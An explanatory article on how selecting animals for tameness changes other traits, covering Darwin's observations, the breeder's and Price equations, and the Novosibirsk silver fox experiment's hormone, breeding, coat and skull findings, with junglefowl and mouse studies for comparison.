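# Side effects of selecting for tameness, in animals, human minds and AI models

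## How can selecting for one trait change others?

Breeders practise artificial selection by letting only some animals reproduce, so that the next generation has more of a trait they want. Other traits often change too, including ones the breeder never looked at, and geneticists call such a change a correlated response. The most famous examples concern tameness, meaning low fear of humans and low aggression towards them, sometimes with active friendliness, as scored in a behavioural test. Geneticists in Novosibirsk have bred silver foxes for tameness since 1959, and they report changes in the foxes' coats, stress hormones, skulls and breeding season. Since 2019 other biologists have openly disputed whether selection for tameness caused those changes. The dispute also bears on hypothetical software copies of human brains, if their makers chose docile people to scan, and on language models,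 which companies train to do what users ask.

### From drooping ears to silver foxes

Charles Darwin wrote in the first chapter of *On the Origin of Species* that every domestic animal has drooping ears in some country. He thought it probable that the ears droop because domestic animals are seldom alarmed and so hardly use their ear muscles, and he believed that offspring inherit the effects of use and disuse. His explanation linked temperament to anatomy, but modern genetics rejects it.

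Darwin also collected pairs of traits with no obvious connection. He wrote that hairless dogs have imperfect teeth, pigeons with feathered feet have skin between their outer toes, and cats with blue eyes are deaf. He concluded that a breeder who keeps augmenting one peculiarity will almost certainly modify other parts unintentionally. He attributed this to "the mysterious laws of the correlation of growth", but had no mechanism for it. He later narrowed the claim about cats, as the variant readings at Darwin Online show. Blue-eyed cats were "invariably" deaf in 1859 and "generally" deaf from 1861. From 1866 the claim covered only cats that are entirely white, and in 1872 he added a report that the deafness occurs only in males.

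Dmitry Belyaev, the Soviet geneticist who began the fox experiment, thought that selecting for tameness changes other traits by disturbing development. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) sets out his reasoning; its author, Lyudmila Trut, worked with him and led the experiment for many years. Piebald coats, wavy hair, short or curled tails, floppy ears and less strictly seasonal breeding recur in mammals that different peoples domesticated at different times and in different places. Biologists now call this set of traits the domestication syndrome. Belyaev thought these animals shared the need to get along with people. An animal's temperament depends on its hormones and neurotransmitters, and the genes that regulate those chemicals also help control early development. Selecting for temperament would therefore disturb development and affect traits all over the body. Because mammals share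 much of this regulatory machinery, the effects should look similar in dogs, pigs and foxes.

The conjecture requires differences in tameness to be partly genetic and selection during domestication to be strong. Trut's group crossed foxes of different temper, swapped newborns between mothers and transplanted embryos, and attributed about 35 per cent of the variation in the foxes' defensive response to genes. As evidence of strong selection, Trut reports that only eight of 50 wild-caught otters, all eight weakly defensive, contributed to the next generation, and that only 14 per cent of wild-caught grey rats left offspring that reached adulthood. The rat figure may overstate selection for tameness, because some rats may have failed to breed in cages because they were ill or could not live on the food, rather than because they were too frightened.

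### Tolerating people and liking them

Taming changes one animal within its lifetime, whereas domestication changes a population genetically over generations. Asian work elephants, for example, are tamed wild individuals and not members of a genetically distinct population reared in captivity, according to the biologist Jared Diamond, whom *The Australian dingo* quotes. One influential older definition of domestication, however, also counted what an animal experiences during its lifetime. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion from 2025, leaves lifetime experience out because every captive animal has it. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* also limits the word to heritable change in a population that results from interactions with humans.

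Studies of the side effects of selection need to look at inherited tameness. A hand-reared fox may be perfectly tame and still have pups as wary as any others. If its stress hormones are low, its upbringing may be the cause, so the low levels don't show what breeding for tameness would do.

Tameness has at least two parts. In *Selective breeding and selection mapping using a novel wild-derived heterogeneous stock*, Matsumoto, Goto and colleagues (2017) separate active tameness, an animal's motivation to approach a human, from passive tameness, its reluctance to avoid one. In earlier tests with seven laboratory strains of mice and ten wild ones, the laboratory mice tolerated a human hand much better than the wild mice did, but were no more inclined to approach it. Generations of life in laboratories had apparently increased passive tameness but not active tameness. The fox breeders' scoring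 allowed for the same distinction. In Trut's account, a fox that lets people stroke it but shows no pleasure ranks below one that wags its tail and whines.

The Swedish work on red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, measures only fear, scoring birds from relaxed exploration to frantic escape or freezing. A bird with the lowest score is unafraid but not necessarily friendly. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* finds that theorists also differ, with some stressing reduced aggression, some reduced fear, and some a stronger inclination to social contact. These traits could depend on different genes, and selecting for them could have different side effects, so a side effect in fearless chickens is only indirect evidence about friendly foxes.

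### How far one generation can move a trait

Selection can only work on differences that parents pass on. Heritability, written $h^2$, is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is due to additive genetic differences, meaning gene effects that add together and that offspring can therefore inherit separately. Matsumoto and colleagues bred mice for the time they spent touching a human hand, and estimated heritability from how much the mice responded to selection. It was 0.205 in one line and 0.07 in the other.

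Tameness has no single heritability, because the heritability of a trait depends on the population and its surroundings. The same group, at a Japanese institute, had earlier compared inbred mouse strains on nine measures of tameness and got heritability values between 0.38 and 0.73.

The breeder's equation gives the change to expect in one generation:

$$R = i \, h^2 \, \sigma$$

Here $R$ is the response, the difference between the average of the offspring and the average of the whole generation their parents came from. The selection intensity $i$ is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds that generation's average, in standard deviations, and $\sigma$ is the trait's standard deviation. If a breeder picks parents at random, $i$ is zero, so $R$ is zero. $R$ is also zero if the breeder picks the calmest animals but they are calm only because they have just eaten, since $h^2$ is then zero.

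### How a second trait comes along

Whether selecting for one trait also changes another depends on their genetic correlation, $r_G$, which measures how closely the genetic influences on the two traits vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. In *Heritability and Genetic Correlations of Fear-Related Behaviour in Red Junglefowl*, Agnvall, Jöngren and colleagues (2012) found that a bird's fear of humans is genetically correlated with its behaviour in other tests, some of fear and some of exploration.

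A genetic correlation cannot be observed directly, so the researchers estimated it from a pedigree. They started with 99 outbred birds, bred three groups by level of fear, and recorded how the birds were related. Their statistical model splits each bird's score into an overall average, an effect of its generation, an effect of its sex, a "breeding value" for what it inherited, and a remainder. The model can separate inheritance from the remainder because closer relatives should have more similar breeding values. Heritability is the variance of the breeding values divided by the sum of that variance and the remainder's variance. To estimate the genetic correlation, the model takes two traits at once and measures whether birds with a high breeding value for one also have a high breeding value for the other. An ordinary correlation between the traits is not enough, because two traits can occur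 together for reasons other than shared inheritance (a badly fed chick may be both small and nervous).

Genetic correlations have two main sources. One is pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits. Darwin's cats are an example: a gene variant that turns the coat white can also remove the pigment cells that the iris needs for its colour and the inner ear needs for hearing. The other source is linkage, the tendency of genes close together on a chromosome to be inherited together. In one of the mouse lines that Matsumoto and colleagues selected for touching a hand, a block of chromosome 11 about 52 million DNA letters long became common. Two regions of the block are associated with the behaviour, and they alone contain 569 protein-coding genes. If any of these genes affects body size or coat, for example, selection for touching hands changed that trait too.

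When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes swap pieces. Over generations, this recombination breaks up blocks of linked genes, but it cannot separate two effects of the same gene. Katajamaa and Jensen (2020), in *Tameness correlates with domestication related traits in a Red Junglefowl intercross*, made use of this. They crossed four birds from a line selected for high fear of humans over eight generations with four from a line selected for low fear, let the descendants mate at random, and tested 113 birds of the third generation. Birds with low fear were still heavier on average. The genes for low fear and for weight are therefore probably either the same genes or neighbours, but the researchers could not tell which, because they did not know how finely recombination had broken up the chromosomes.

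With a genetic correlation in hand, the expected change in an unselected trait $Y$, when the breeder selects only on $X$, is

$$CR_Y = i \, h_X \, h_Y \, r_G \, \sigma_Y$$

where $h_X$ and $h_Y$ are the square roots of the two heritabilities. The terms multiply, so if any of them is zero the second trait stays where it is, however hard the breeder selects. Some traits do seem to stay put. Agnvall and Jensen (2016), in *Effects of Divergent Selection for Fear of Humans on Behaviour*, report that five generations of selection for low fear had no effect on how junglefowl foraged and explored, although the selection had by then altered their growth, metabolism and reproduction.

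### A worked example

Suppose a breeder breeds from only the tamest 5 per cent of males and the tamest 20 per cent of females. If tameness follows a bell curve, these males average about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the females about 1.40. Each sex supplies half the genes of the next generation, so the selection intensity is the average of the two figures, about 1.73.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
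|---|---|---|
| Males that breed | 5% | Trut, who gives 4 or 5% |
| Females that breed | 20% | Trut, who gives about 20% |
| Heritability of the selected trait | 0.35 | Trut's figure for the defensive response |
| Shape of the distribution | bell curve | assumed |
| Heritability of the second trait | 0.25 | assumed |
| Genetic correlation | 0.3, or 0 | assumed |

Tameness then changes by 1.73 × 0.35, or about 0.61 standard deviations, in a generation. The second trait changes by 1.73 × 0.59 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.15 standard deviations. If the genetic correlation is 0, the second trait does not change.

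A small shift of 0.15 standard deviations per generation adds up to about 1.5 standard deviations over ten generations. Suppose an animal shows a trait only when some underlying quantity with a bell-shaped distribution passes a threshold. If 1 per cent of the animals showed the trait at the start, about one in five would show it after ten generations, an increase the breeder would notice and might well consider dramatic.

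These figures are generous for the foxes. Trut does not say that her 35 per cent is purely additive, and only the additive part contributes to the response to selection. Her estimate also dates from the early 1960s, while the breeding percentages describe the years just before 1999. The breeders sorted foxes into only a few classes, so once most foxes are in the top class, they cannot pick out the best 5 per cent by class alone. Selection also uses up genetic variation, so responses tend to slow.

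If the selected trait's heritability is 0.07 or 0.205, as in the mouse experiment, instead of 0.35, the direct response drops to between 0.12 and 0.35 standard deviations, and the second trait's response to between 0.07 and 0.12. The side effect shrinks less than the intended effect because it depends on the square root of the selected trait's heritability, while the intended effect depends on the heritability itself. All else equal, selecting for a less heritable trait therefore produces a larger side effect for each unit of progress.

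### What the many-trait equation leaves open

Real animals have more than two traits, and selection may act on several at once. The general form is

$$\Delta \mathbf{z} = \mathbf{G} \boldsymbol{\beta}$$

The vector $\Delta \mathbf{z}$ lists the change in each trait's average. The vector $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ lists how strongly selection acts on each trait directly. $\mathbf{G}$ is a table with the additive genetic variance of each trait on its diagonal and, everywhere else, the genetic covariance of each pair (the genetic correlation before anyone rescales it to lie between −1 and 1). For tameness as trait 1 and ear shape as trait 2, the second line of the equation reads

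$$\Delta z_2 = G_{21}\,\beta_1 + G_{22}\,\beta_2$$

If the breeder selects on tameness alone, $\beta_2$ is zero and the ears change only through $G_{21}$, their genetic covariance with tameness. But if somebody also prefers floppy-eared pups, even without noticing it, $\beta_2$ is not zero and the ears change through their own heritability. The fox dispute is hard to settle mostly because both situations can produce the same $\Delta z_2$, so a researcher who has only the before and after measurements cannot work out which term caused the change.

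$\mathbf{G}$ also changes during selection. The later mouse paper *Combined change of behavioral traits for domestication and gene‐networks in mice* reports that five of nine measures of tameness changed under selection. Time spent touching the hand and time spent facing it grouped together in the selected mice but not in the unselected ones. These groupings are associations between scores, not estimates of $\mathbf{G}$, and the breeders had used both measures to choose parents. Still, it would be unwise to measure genetic correlations only in the founders and rely on them thirty generations later.

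### Breeding success, with or without a reason

All these formulas are special cases of a rule that George Price published in 1970:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w \, \Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Each parent has a trait value $z$ and leaves $w$ offspring, $\bar{w}$ is the average number of offspring, and $\Delta z$ is the difference between a parent's value and the average of its offspring. The term on the left is the change in the population's average. A trait's average rises if the trait covaries with reproductive success, so that individuals with more of it leave more offspring, unless the offspring fall below their parents' values by enough to cancel the gain. The term with $\Delta z$ measures this drop, which cancels the whole gain if the trait is not heritable.

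When a breeder lets only tame foxes reproduce, tameness covaries with the number of pups. Any other heritable trait that is more common among the foxes that breed also covaries with the number of pups, so it increases too. The equation includes neither genes nor causes. The covariance may come from shared genes, or from chance in which few animals the breeder picked that year.

Chance matters a good deal in small populations. Genetic drift is a chance change in gene frequencies in a small population. In the mice, the variant on chromosome 11 that became so common in one selected line disappeared from the other selected line within the first few generations, apparently by chance. A founder effect is a similar accident that occurs when a population starts from a few individuals. Trut says the fox experiment began with 30 males and 100 vixens, mostly from one commercial farm in Estonia, so any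 unusual trait common on that farm was common among the founders before selection began.

Before breeding from a stock that combined eight wild strains, Matsumoto and colleagues simulated genetic drift. They found that with 16 breeding pairs in each generation and no selection, nearly 60 per cent of positions in the genome would lose at least one founder variant within 12 generations. An earlier estimate for eight pairs was 98 per cent. So they kept two selected lines and two unselected ones. Having two selected lines revealed that the same selection rule could produce different results, with average contact scores of 3.44 in one and 7.17 in the other, compared with about 1 in both unselected lines.

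### Four explanations for a side effect

A report that animals became tame and also changed in some other way has four possible explanations. Belyaev's is that the genes that make the animals tame also cause the other change. The most discussed recent version of this idea traces the whole domestication syndrome to neural crest cells, embryonic cells that give rise to pigment cells, parts of the face and part of the adrenal glands, among other tissues. If shared genes are responsible, the side effect should also appear in separate lines that are tame because of the same genes, and it should stay linked to tameness however much the animals are crossed.

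Linkage can also make two traits change together, but only for a while. If a gene variant for tameness sits close to one for a white patch on the founders' chromosomes, a breeder who selects for tameness gets both. In another population, the tameness variant may sit next to one for a dark coat, and in either population recombination will eventually separate the two. Linkage can therefore explain a side effect in one herd, but it is unlikely to explain why pigs, dogs and foxes all show the same one.

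Chance can also change traits, through drift, founder effects and inbreeding, which is hard to avoid in small populations. The remedy is to repeat the whole experiment. Two lines selected in the same way will drift in different directions about as often as in the same one, so a change that appears in both is harder to attribute to chance. Crossing the lines also helps, because accidental differences in unrelated genes separate in the descendants, while traits influenced by the same gene or neighbouring genes stay together. Crossing helps less when it starts from eight birds, as the junglefowl cross did.

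The remaining possibility is that direct selection or the environment changed the other trait, and tameness was not involved. *Domestication affects the structure, development and stability of biobehavioural profiles* lists several pressures on captive animals besides selection for tameness. Predators and food shortages no longer weed them out, people choose them for productivity and fertility, and captivity itself favours some animals over others. Darwin reported that farmers in Florida (Virginia, in his last edition) raised only black piglets because, they said, pigs of any other colour lost their hooves after eating a plant called paint-root. If such a herd had also grown calmer over the years, an observer might have wrongly concluded that colour and temperament were linked.

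An effect of the environment can look like an inherited one. Biswa, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Increased abundance of Limosilactobacillus reuteri in the gut*, returned to the tame mice in their 27th generation and found that they had more of one gut bacterium than the unselected lines, and more of the hormone oxytocin in their blood. They then put a strain of the bacterium in the drinking water of unselected mice for 21 days after weaning. Those mice had higher oxytocin afterwards and were more willing to approach a human hand, with no change in their genes. The researchers attribute the difference in gut bacteria to selection, since all the mice ate the same sterilised food and lived in the same room. But the lines lived on separate racks, and young mice pick up gut bacteria from their mothers, so a line could in principle pass on part of its tameness, along with any other effects of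 the bacterium, without passing on a gene for it.

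## What did the fox experiment do, and what changed in the foxes?

Belyaev took his 30 males and 100 vixens from fur farms. Their ancestors had lived in cages for decades, first in Canada and then in the Soviet Union, and Trut (1999) writes that the founders were already tamer than wild foxes. Some retellings omit this. In *The silver fox domestication experiment*, Dugatkin (2018) describes the starting stock as in effect a wild population. The experiment can therefore show the effect of selecting for tameness only in farm foxes, which had already begun to differ from wild ones.

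### Choosing the parents

Trut's 2017 memoir, *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, describes the tests of the first years. She put on gloves two inches thick, stood by the closed cage, then opened the door and put a stick inside. The calmest foxes got the highest scores. She tested hundreds of foxes a year, and most attacked or cowered at the back of the cage. A few watched without reacting, and those became the parents of the next generation. So the early selection was for passive tameness, since a fox could get a top score without showing any interest in people.

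In Trut's 1999 account, an experimenter offers each one-month-old pup food by hand while trying to stroke and hold it. The experimenter does this once in a cage and once in an enclosure with other pups, where the pup can choose between the person and its companions. The test is repeated every month until the pup is six or seven months old. About a month later, when the foxes are sexually mature, the breeders assign each one to a class. *Genetics of behavior in the silver fox* (Kukekova, Temnykh and colleagues, 2011) gives a numerical scale with matching descriptions.

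| Class | Score | How the fox behaves |
|---|---|---|
| III | 0.5–1 | Flees, or bites when somebody strokes or handles it, but takes food from the hand |
| II | 1.5–2 | Lets people stroke and handle it, without any friendly response |
| I | 2.5–3 | Wags its tail and whines |
| IE, the "domesticated elite" | 3.5–4 | Whimpers for attention, and sniffs and licks people, from before the age of one month |

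The breeders added Class IE in the sixth generation, when some foxes had become friendlier than Class I required. By 1999, according to Trut, even foxes in Class III, the lowest class, were tamer than the calmest foxes on ordinary farms.

Dugatkin writes that the tamest 10 per cent became parents in each generation, which roughly agrees with Trut's separate figures for males and females.

The breeders did not train the foxes, and they kept contact with people brief and timed, so that tameness would be inherited rather than learned from keepers. Pups stay with their mother until they are six weeks to two months old, then with their littermates, and from three months each lives alone in a cage. These limits on contact reduce learned tameness but cannot rule it out, because the monthly tests also involve handling. A pup that enjoys its first contact with a person's hand may approach more readily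 at the next test.

To avoid inbreeding, the team brought in foxes from commercial farms. Trut reports that this kept the inbreeding coefficient between 0.02 and 0.07. The coefficient is the probability that an animal's two copies of a gene both descend from a single copy in some ancestor. Trut concludes that a pup with a novel trait had only a 2 to 7 per cent chance of having got it through inbreeding. That doesn't follow for a rare recessive trait, which shows only in animals with two copies of a variant, because inbreeding is much more common among pups with such a trait than among pups in general. Suppose that the variant makes up 1 per cent of the herd's copies of the gene and the coefficient is 0.05. About six pups in 10,000 will then show the trait, and in five of those six both copies will come from the same ancestral copy. Trut also points out that some of the new traits are dominant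 or partly dominant, which is a better argument that inbreeding didn't cause those traits.

Outcrossing diluted the tame line with genes from foxes that nobody had selected for tameness, and could also introduce any colour variant found on a commercial farm.

### Two lines for comparison

The team also bred a line for aggression towards people. Kukekova and colleagues explain that life on a farm selects for some tameness even when nobody intends it, so ordinary farm foxes are not a neutral baseline. As evidence, they cite free-living foxes that have the coat colours of farm strains and avoid people less than red foxes do. These foxes are probably descended from escaped farm animals.

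The aggressive line has its own scale, from 0 down to −4. A fox's score depends on how near the experimenter can come before it reacts. At −4 the fox snarls at the first sight of a person and attacks when somebody stands beside its closed cage. At −2 it reacts only when a protected arm moves towards it through the open door. At −1.5 it stays calm until somebody tries to touch it. After many generations, no fox in the line scores milder than −1.5.

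Differences are easier to detect when tame foxes are compared with aggressive ones, because breeders selected the two lines for opposite behavior, but the comparison cannot show which line changed. If tame foxes have less of a hormone than aggressive ones, selection for tameness may have lowered it or selection for aggression may have raised it. Telling which happened requires a comparison with unselected farm foxes, which several of the studies below did not include.

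Trut counts 45,000 foxes over the experiment's first 40 years. The breeding herd numbered 700 in 1996, but during Russia's economic crisis the institute could no longer pay for feed or salaries, and by 1999 about 100 foxes remained. Later studies of tame foxes therefore draw largely on the descendants of a very small group.

### Separating a vixen's genes from her care

A pup may resemble its mother because it has her genes, because it developed in her womb, or because she reared it. If these influences simply add up, the variation in a herd's behaviour has four parts:

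$$V_{\text{total}} = V_{\text{genes}} + V_{\text{womb}} + V_{\text{rearing}} + V_{\text{other}}$$

Trut's group used two procedures to separate genetic from maternal effects. One was cross-fostering, in which they gave newborn pups of tame mothers to aggressive mothers and vice versa. Simpson (2020) reports in *Fear and Foxes* that the pups took after their genetic parents, not the mothers that reared them. Rearing was therefore not the main reason pups resembled their parents, but cross-fostering could not rule out effects of the womb, since the pups had developed in their genetic mothers.

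Embryo transfer removes most of that influence too. In her memoir, Trut describes anaesthetising a tame and an aggressive female, each about a week pregnant. A fox's uterus has two branches, called horns, and in each female both contained embryos. Trut removed the embryos from one of the donor's horns and kept them in a nutritive liquid. She then emptied one of the recipient's horns and put the donor's embryos there, leaving the recipient's own embryos in the other. Seven weeks later the recipient gave birth to a mixed litter, and coat colour, which is inherited, identified each pup's genetic mother.

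The foster pups behaved like their genetic mothers. Trut remembers one aggressive vixen whose tame foster pups could barely walk but hurried to the cage door, wagging their tails, whenever a person stood there. The vixen growled, took them by the neck and threw them back into the nest. Her own pups growled at people and ran to the nest by themselves. The design is strong because the same vixen carried both kinds of pup and raised them in the same nest. Its weakness is that observers identified the pups by coat colour, so they knew which ones to expect to be tame.

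These procedures show that genes matter, but they do not by themselves show how much. Trut's estimate of 35 per cent for the defensive response means that $V_{\text{genes}}/V_{\text{total}}$ is about 0.35, but her 1999 article gives no calculation. The article dates the crosses, the fostering and the transfers to the early 1960s, whereas Kukekova and colleagues date the fostering and the transfers to the late 1970s. The later date is more plausible for the transfers, because they used a line that the team had already bred for aggression over several generations. The estimate may therefore rest mainly on the earlier crosses among ordinary farm foxes.

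Simpson's description of tameness in foxes as highly heritable is compatible with the 35 per cent figure because the two concern different comparisons. The 35 per cent describes differences among foxes in one population, where luck, illness and mood also affect how a fox reacts to a hand. The fostering and transfer results concern the gap between two lines after generations of opposite selection. Genetic differences build up over those generations while the cages and food stay much the same, so nearly all of the gap can be genetic even if most of the variation within a population is not.

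Later crosses between the lines support this. Kukekova and colleagues describe 1,003 foxes, including tame and aggressive animals, their offspring, and several further crosses. Researchers filmed each fox in a standard test and noted which of 98 details were present, such as tail wagging or pinned-back ears. They then looked for principal components, the weighted combinations of these details that capture as much of the variation as possible. The first captured 33 per cent of the variation and separated tame from aggressive foxes. Offspring of one tame and one aggressive parent fell in between, and the average score for each type of cross rose with its share of tame ancestry. The second captured 9 per cent and roughly distinguished bold foxes from shy ones. It did not follow ancestry in this way, so boldness seems largely separate from what the breeders had selected.

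### How tame the foxes became

Trut recalls that the foxes of the first few generations tolerated people but did not enjoy their company. In the fourth and fifth generations, some pups wagged their tails when she approached. The first elite foxes appeared in the sixth generation and made up 2 per cent of the tame line. Elite foxes were 18 per cent of pups by the tenth generation and 35 per cent by the twentieth. By 1999, after 30 to 35 generations, their share was 70 to 80 per cent. In 2017, after 58 generations, Trut put it at about 70 per cent, so it had stopped rising.

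These percentages can be roughly compared with the gain of 0.61 standard deviations a generation predicted in the worked example. Suppose that tameness follows a bell curve of constant width, and that a fox counts as elite once it passes a fixed point. For the elite share to rise from 2 to 75 per cent, average tameness has to rise by about 2.7 standard deviations. Over 24 to 29 generations, that is about 0.1 a generation, a sixth of the predicted gain. Progress was faster at first, at nearly 0.3 a generation between the sixth and the tenth. The outcrossing and the coarse classes must have reduced the gain, and the additive heritability may also have been well below 0.35. The 1999 figure may even overstate the progress, if the staff kept their tamest foxes when they cut the herd to 100.

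The friendliness was directed at people. According to Trut, when several tame pups shared an enclosure, they competed for the handler's attention and snarled fiercely at one another. Kukekova and colleagues, however, describe tame foxes as playful and friendly with their own species too, and report that they keep playing into adulthood, whereas unselected foxes stop after the juvenile period. Low aggression towards humans evidently does not guarantee low aggression in general, at least when the animals have something to compete for.

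The best-known fox is Pushinka, a pregnant one-year-old from the elite class, with whom Trut moved into a small house on the farm in March 1974. At first Pushinka raced about and refused food, but she settled within a week or so, and later she lay at Trut's feet and waited for her at the door. One evening in July she ran at an approaching stranger, who turned out to be the night guard, and barked like a guard dog. Trut had never seen her do this, and took it as decisive evidence that doglike loyalty could emerge in foxes after 15 years of selection. The evidence is weak, because Pushinka had lived closely with people for more than three months and no unselected fox had the same upbringing for comparison, so the effects of inherited tameness can't be separated from those of taming.

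### Stress hormones and the age of fear

Corticosteroids are hormones that the outer part of the adrenal gland releases under stress. Trut reports that after 12 generations, the resting level in the blood of tame foxes was slightly more than half that of a control group. After 28 to 30 generations it had halved again, which would put it at about a quarter of the original control level. The tame foxes' adrenal glands also reacted less sharply to emotional stress, and Dugatkin adds that the glands became smaller over the generations.

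The pituitary gland, at the base of the brain, releases a hormone called ACTH, which makes the adrenal glands release corticosteroids. Tame foxes have less ACTH in their blood, and Simpson describes an attempt to find out why. The pituitary makes ACTH by cutting up a larger protein. The gene for that protein was equally active in tame and aggressive foxes, so its activity does not explain the low level. Of 18,940 genes active in the pituitary, 346 differed in activity between the two lines. Some of them help cells secrete their contents, which suggests that tame foxes may make as much ACTH as aggressive ones but release less. The comparison did not include unselected foxes.

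The brains of tame foxes contain more serotonin than those of control foxes. They also contain more of the enzyme that cells need to make serotonin and more of its main breakdown product. Trut considers serotonin a leading inhibitor of aggression.

Whether these hormone differences count as a side effect is debatable. Farm foxes see people every day, so a fox that fears people will often have higher stress hormones than one that does not, because it is frightened more often. The lower levels in tame foxes may be part of how tameness works or a consequence of it, and in either case they would not show that selecting for temperament also changes unrelated traits.

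The timing of development changed too. Unselected pups start to respond to sounds on day 16 and have their eyes fully open by day 18 or 19. Tame pups respond to sounds two days earlier and fully open their eyes one day earlier. Unselected pups first show fear at six weeks, and tame pups at nine weeks or later. Kukekova and colleagues give matching figures for the sensitive period, when a young animal readily forms social bonds. It lasts 60 days in tame foxes and less than 45 in unselected ones. Because tame pups hear and see earlier and begin to fear unfamiliar things later, they have more time to get used to people.

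Trut connects the delay to corticosteroids, which in foxes rise steeply between two and four months of age and reach adult levels by eight months. The further selection had gone in a fox's ancestry, the later its fear and hormone surge appeared. Of all the reported changes, this one has the clearest tie to tameness because it suggests how a fox becomes tame. Unlike an ordinary pup, a tame pup has not begun to fear people by its second monthly test.

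### Breeding earlier, and for longer

Wild foxes mature at about eight months and mate once a year, between late January and late March in Siberia. Litters range from one to thirteen pups and average four or five. Fur farmers had tried and failed for decades to get foxes to breed more than once a year. Belyaev hoped that selecting for tameness would indirectly make them breed more often.

Selecting foxes for tameness changed their breeding less than the team had expected. According to Trut, tame foxes mature about a month earlier than unselected ones and have one more pup per litter on average. The mating season also grew longer. Some females mated in November or December, or in April or May, and a few mated twice in a year. In 40 years, no pup from an out-of-season mating survived to adulthood. Trut admits that the team had expected year-round breeding and did not know why it had not appeared.

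Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, report that 16 per cent of tame foxes had a longer breeding season. They report no increase in fecundity, citing a 1975 paper by Belyaev and Trut. That conflicts with the larger litters in Trut's 1999 account, unless the increase came in the later generations. Litter size is hard to interpret in any case, because a vixen with more pups provides more candidates for the tameness test. Litter size therefore comes under some direct selection even if the breeders ignore it.

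Fear alone could explain the change in breeding season. Lord and colleagues point out that chronic stress suppresses reproduction in captive animals, and that the unselected foxes had higher corticosteroid levels. They also cite an early result from Novosibirsk, where less fearful foxes bred earlier in the year and a fox that became more fearful with age no longer bred early. Inherited differences in reproductive timing would not change with a fox's fear, so the pattern fits better if calmness itself brings foxes into season sooner.

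A less well-known difference is in the proportion of males at birth. Trut (1996), in *Sex ratio in silver foxes*, combined the births from 1978 to 1993 and found that 53.8 per cent of tame pups were male, against 51.1 per cent in the commercial control herd. If the margins she gives are standard errors, the gap is about three times its own standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. But the proportion of males tended to rise in both herds, and selection for tameness cannot have caused the rise in the control herd.

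### Coats, tails and ears

The foxes became famous for their visible changes. Trut dates the first to the eighth to tenth generations, when some foxes lost pigment in patches of their coats. Floppy ears and rolled tails came next. Dugatkin's review includes a 1969 picture of Mechta, the first tame fox with floppy ears. After 15 to 20 generations, the breeders noticed foxes with shorter legs and tails, and others with underbites or overbites.

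Lord and colleagues compiled the frequencies:

| Trait | Tame line | Unselected foxes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | 12 |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | 9 |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | 5 |
| Delayed ear raising | 0.23% | 0.17% | 1.4 |

Most tame foxes look like ordinary silver foxes. Nearly nine in ten have no white patches, and more than nine in ten have a normal tail. Brown mottling is five times as common in the tame line, but that is still only 45 foxes in 10,000, compared with nine. Trut says the novel traits are fairly rare, and that most occur at rates from a few foxes per 10,000 to a few per 100. Photographs of piebald, floppy-eared foxes could easily make these traits seem more common than they are.

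All four traits also occur in unselected foxes, so selection made existing traits more common rather than creating them. Lord and colleagues note that the original reports give no test of statistical significance. For white patches and curled tails, a sample of a hundred foxes from each group would be enough to rule out a sampling fluke. For the ears, no realistic sample would be enough. Even if all 45,000 foxes of the first 40 years had been checked, with half in each group, the gap of 0.06 percentage points would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. Even the large gaps are weaker evidence than they would be if the foxes were unrelated, because a variant that one popular sire happened to carry can reach hundreds of descendants in a line.

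The ear and tail figures are also easy to misread. "Delayed ear raising" means that a pup's ears are still floppy after three weeks. They may stand up later, so the 0.23 per cent is not a count of floppy-eared adults. Lord and colleagues point out that a relaxed fox lets its tail hang and an aroused one raises it. A tame fox that gets excited when people approach will therefore raise its tail more often when observed. Some of the curled tails may be friendly behaviour, which the breeders were selecting for, rather than a change in the tail itself.

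### The Star gene

Belyaev traced the white patches to a gene he named Star. Trut and her colleague Lyudmila Prasolova later worked out part of what it does. The cells that colour a fox's coat form in the neural crest and migrate to the skin, normally from about day 28 to 31 of the embryo's development. In foxes with even one copy of the Star variant, the cells reach certain areas two days late on average. Trut suggests that the late cells may die, which would leave the skin there without pigment. Foxes with two copies can have large white areas, like those of some dog breeds.

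Star, a gene that causes white spotting, is inherited in an odd way. Belyaev, Ruvinsky and Trut (1981), in *Inherited activation-inactivation of the star [piebald spotting] gene in foxes*, report that white spotting appeared afresh in the tame line at a rate of more than one in a hundred, thousands of times the normal rate of new mutations in any one gene. They examined ten family groups in which the spotting had arisen independently, and attributed it to Star in at least seven. When both parents have one copy of Star, a quarter of the pups should have two, but far fewer foxes looked as if they did. The researchers argued that embryo deaths could not adequately explain the shortage. Some foxes that breeding had shown to have two copies looked like foxes with one, and their offspring inherited the spotting as if they had only one. The researchers concluded that the gene can switch on and off,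 and that offspring inherit its on or off state.

A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that Star is incompletely penetrant, meaning that a fox can have the variant and show no spots. Two unspotted parents can therefore produce a spotted pup without any new mutation. Osadchuk, a researcher at the Novosibirsk institute, states in a conference abstract that the mutation was first found in ordinary farm-bred foxes, although it became most common in the tame line. The founders could have carried the variant, or it could have arrived with the commercial foxes that the team brought in. Incomplete penetrance also weakens Trut's argument that the original population cannot have had hidden carriers of dominant traits.

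One of the 1981 results does suggest a connection with temperament, because foxes with the variant were more likely to show spots if their mothers were tame rather than aggressive. The spots could therefore have become more common in the tame line even if the variant had not. The cause might be the mother's hormones during pregnancy or other genes that differ between the lines. Either way, the increase in spots would be a real side effect of tameness, but it would come from revealing a variant the foxes already had.

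### Skulls and limb bones

In 1990 and 1991 the Novosibirsk team noticed abnormal jaws and skulls in some foxes and began to measure them. Trut reported in 1999 that the skulls of tame foxes tended to be lower and narrower than those of farmed controls, with shorter and wider snouts. Tame males' skulls had also become more like females' in proportion, although they were still larger in volume. The breeders had not selected for size, and the tame foxes were, if anything, slightly longer than the founders.

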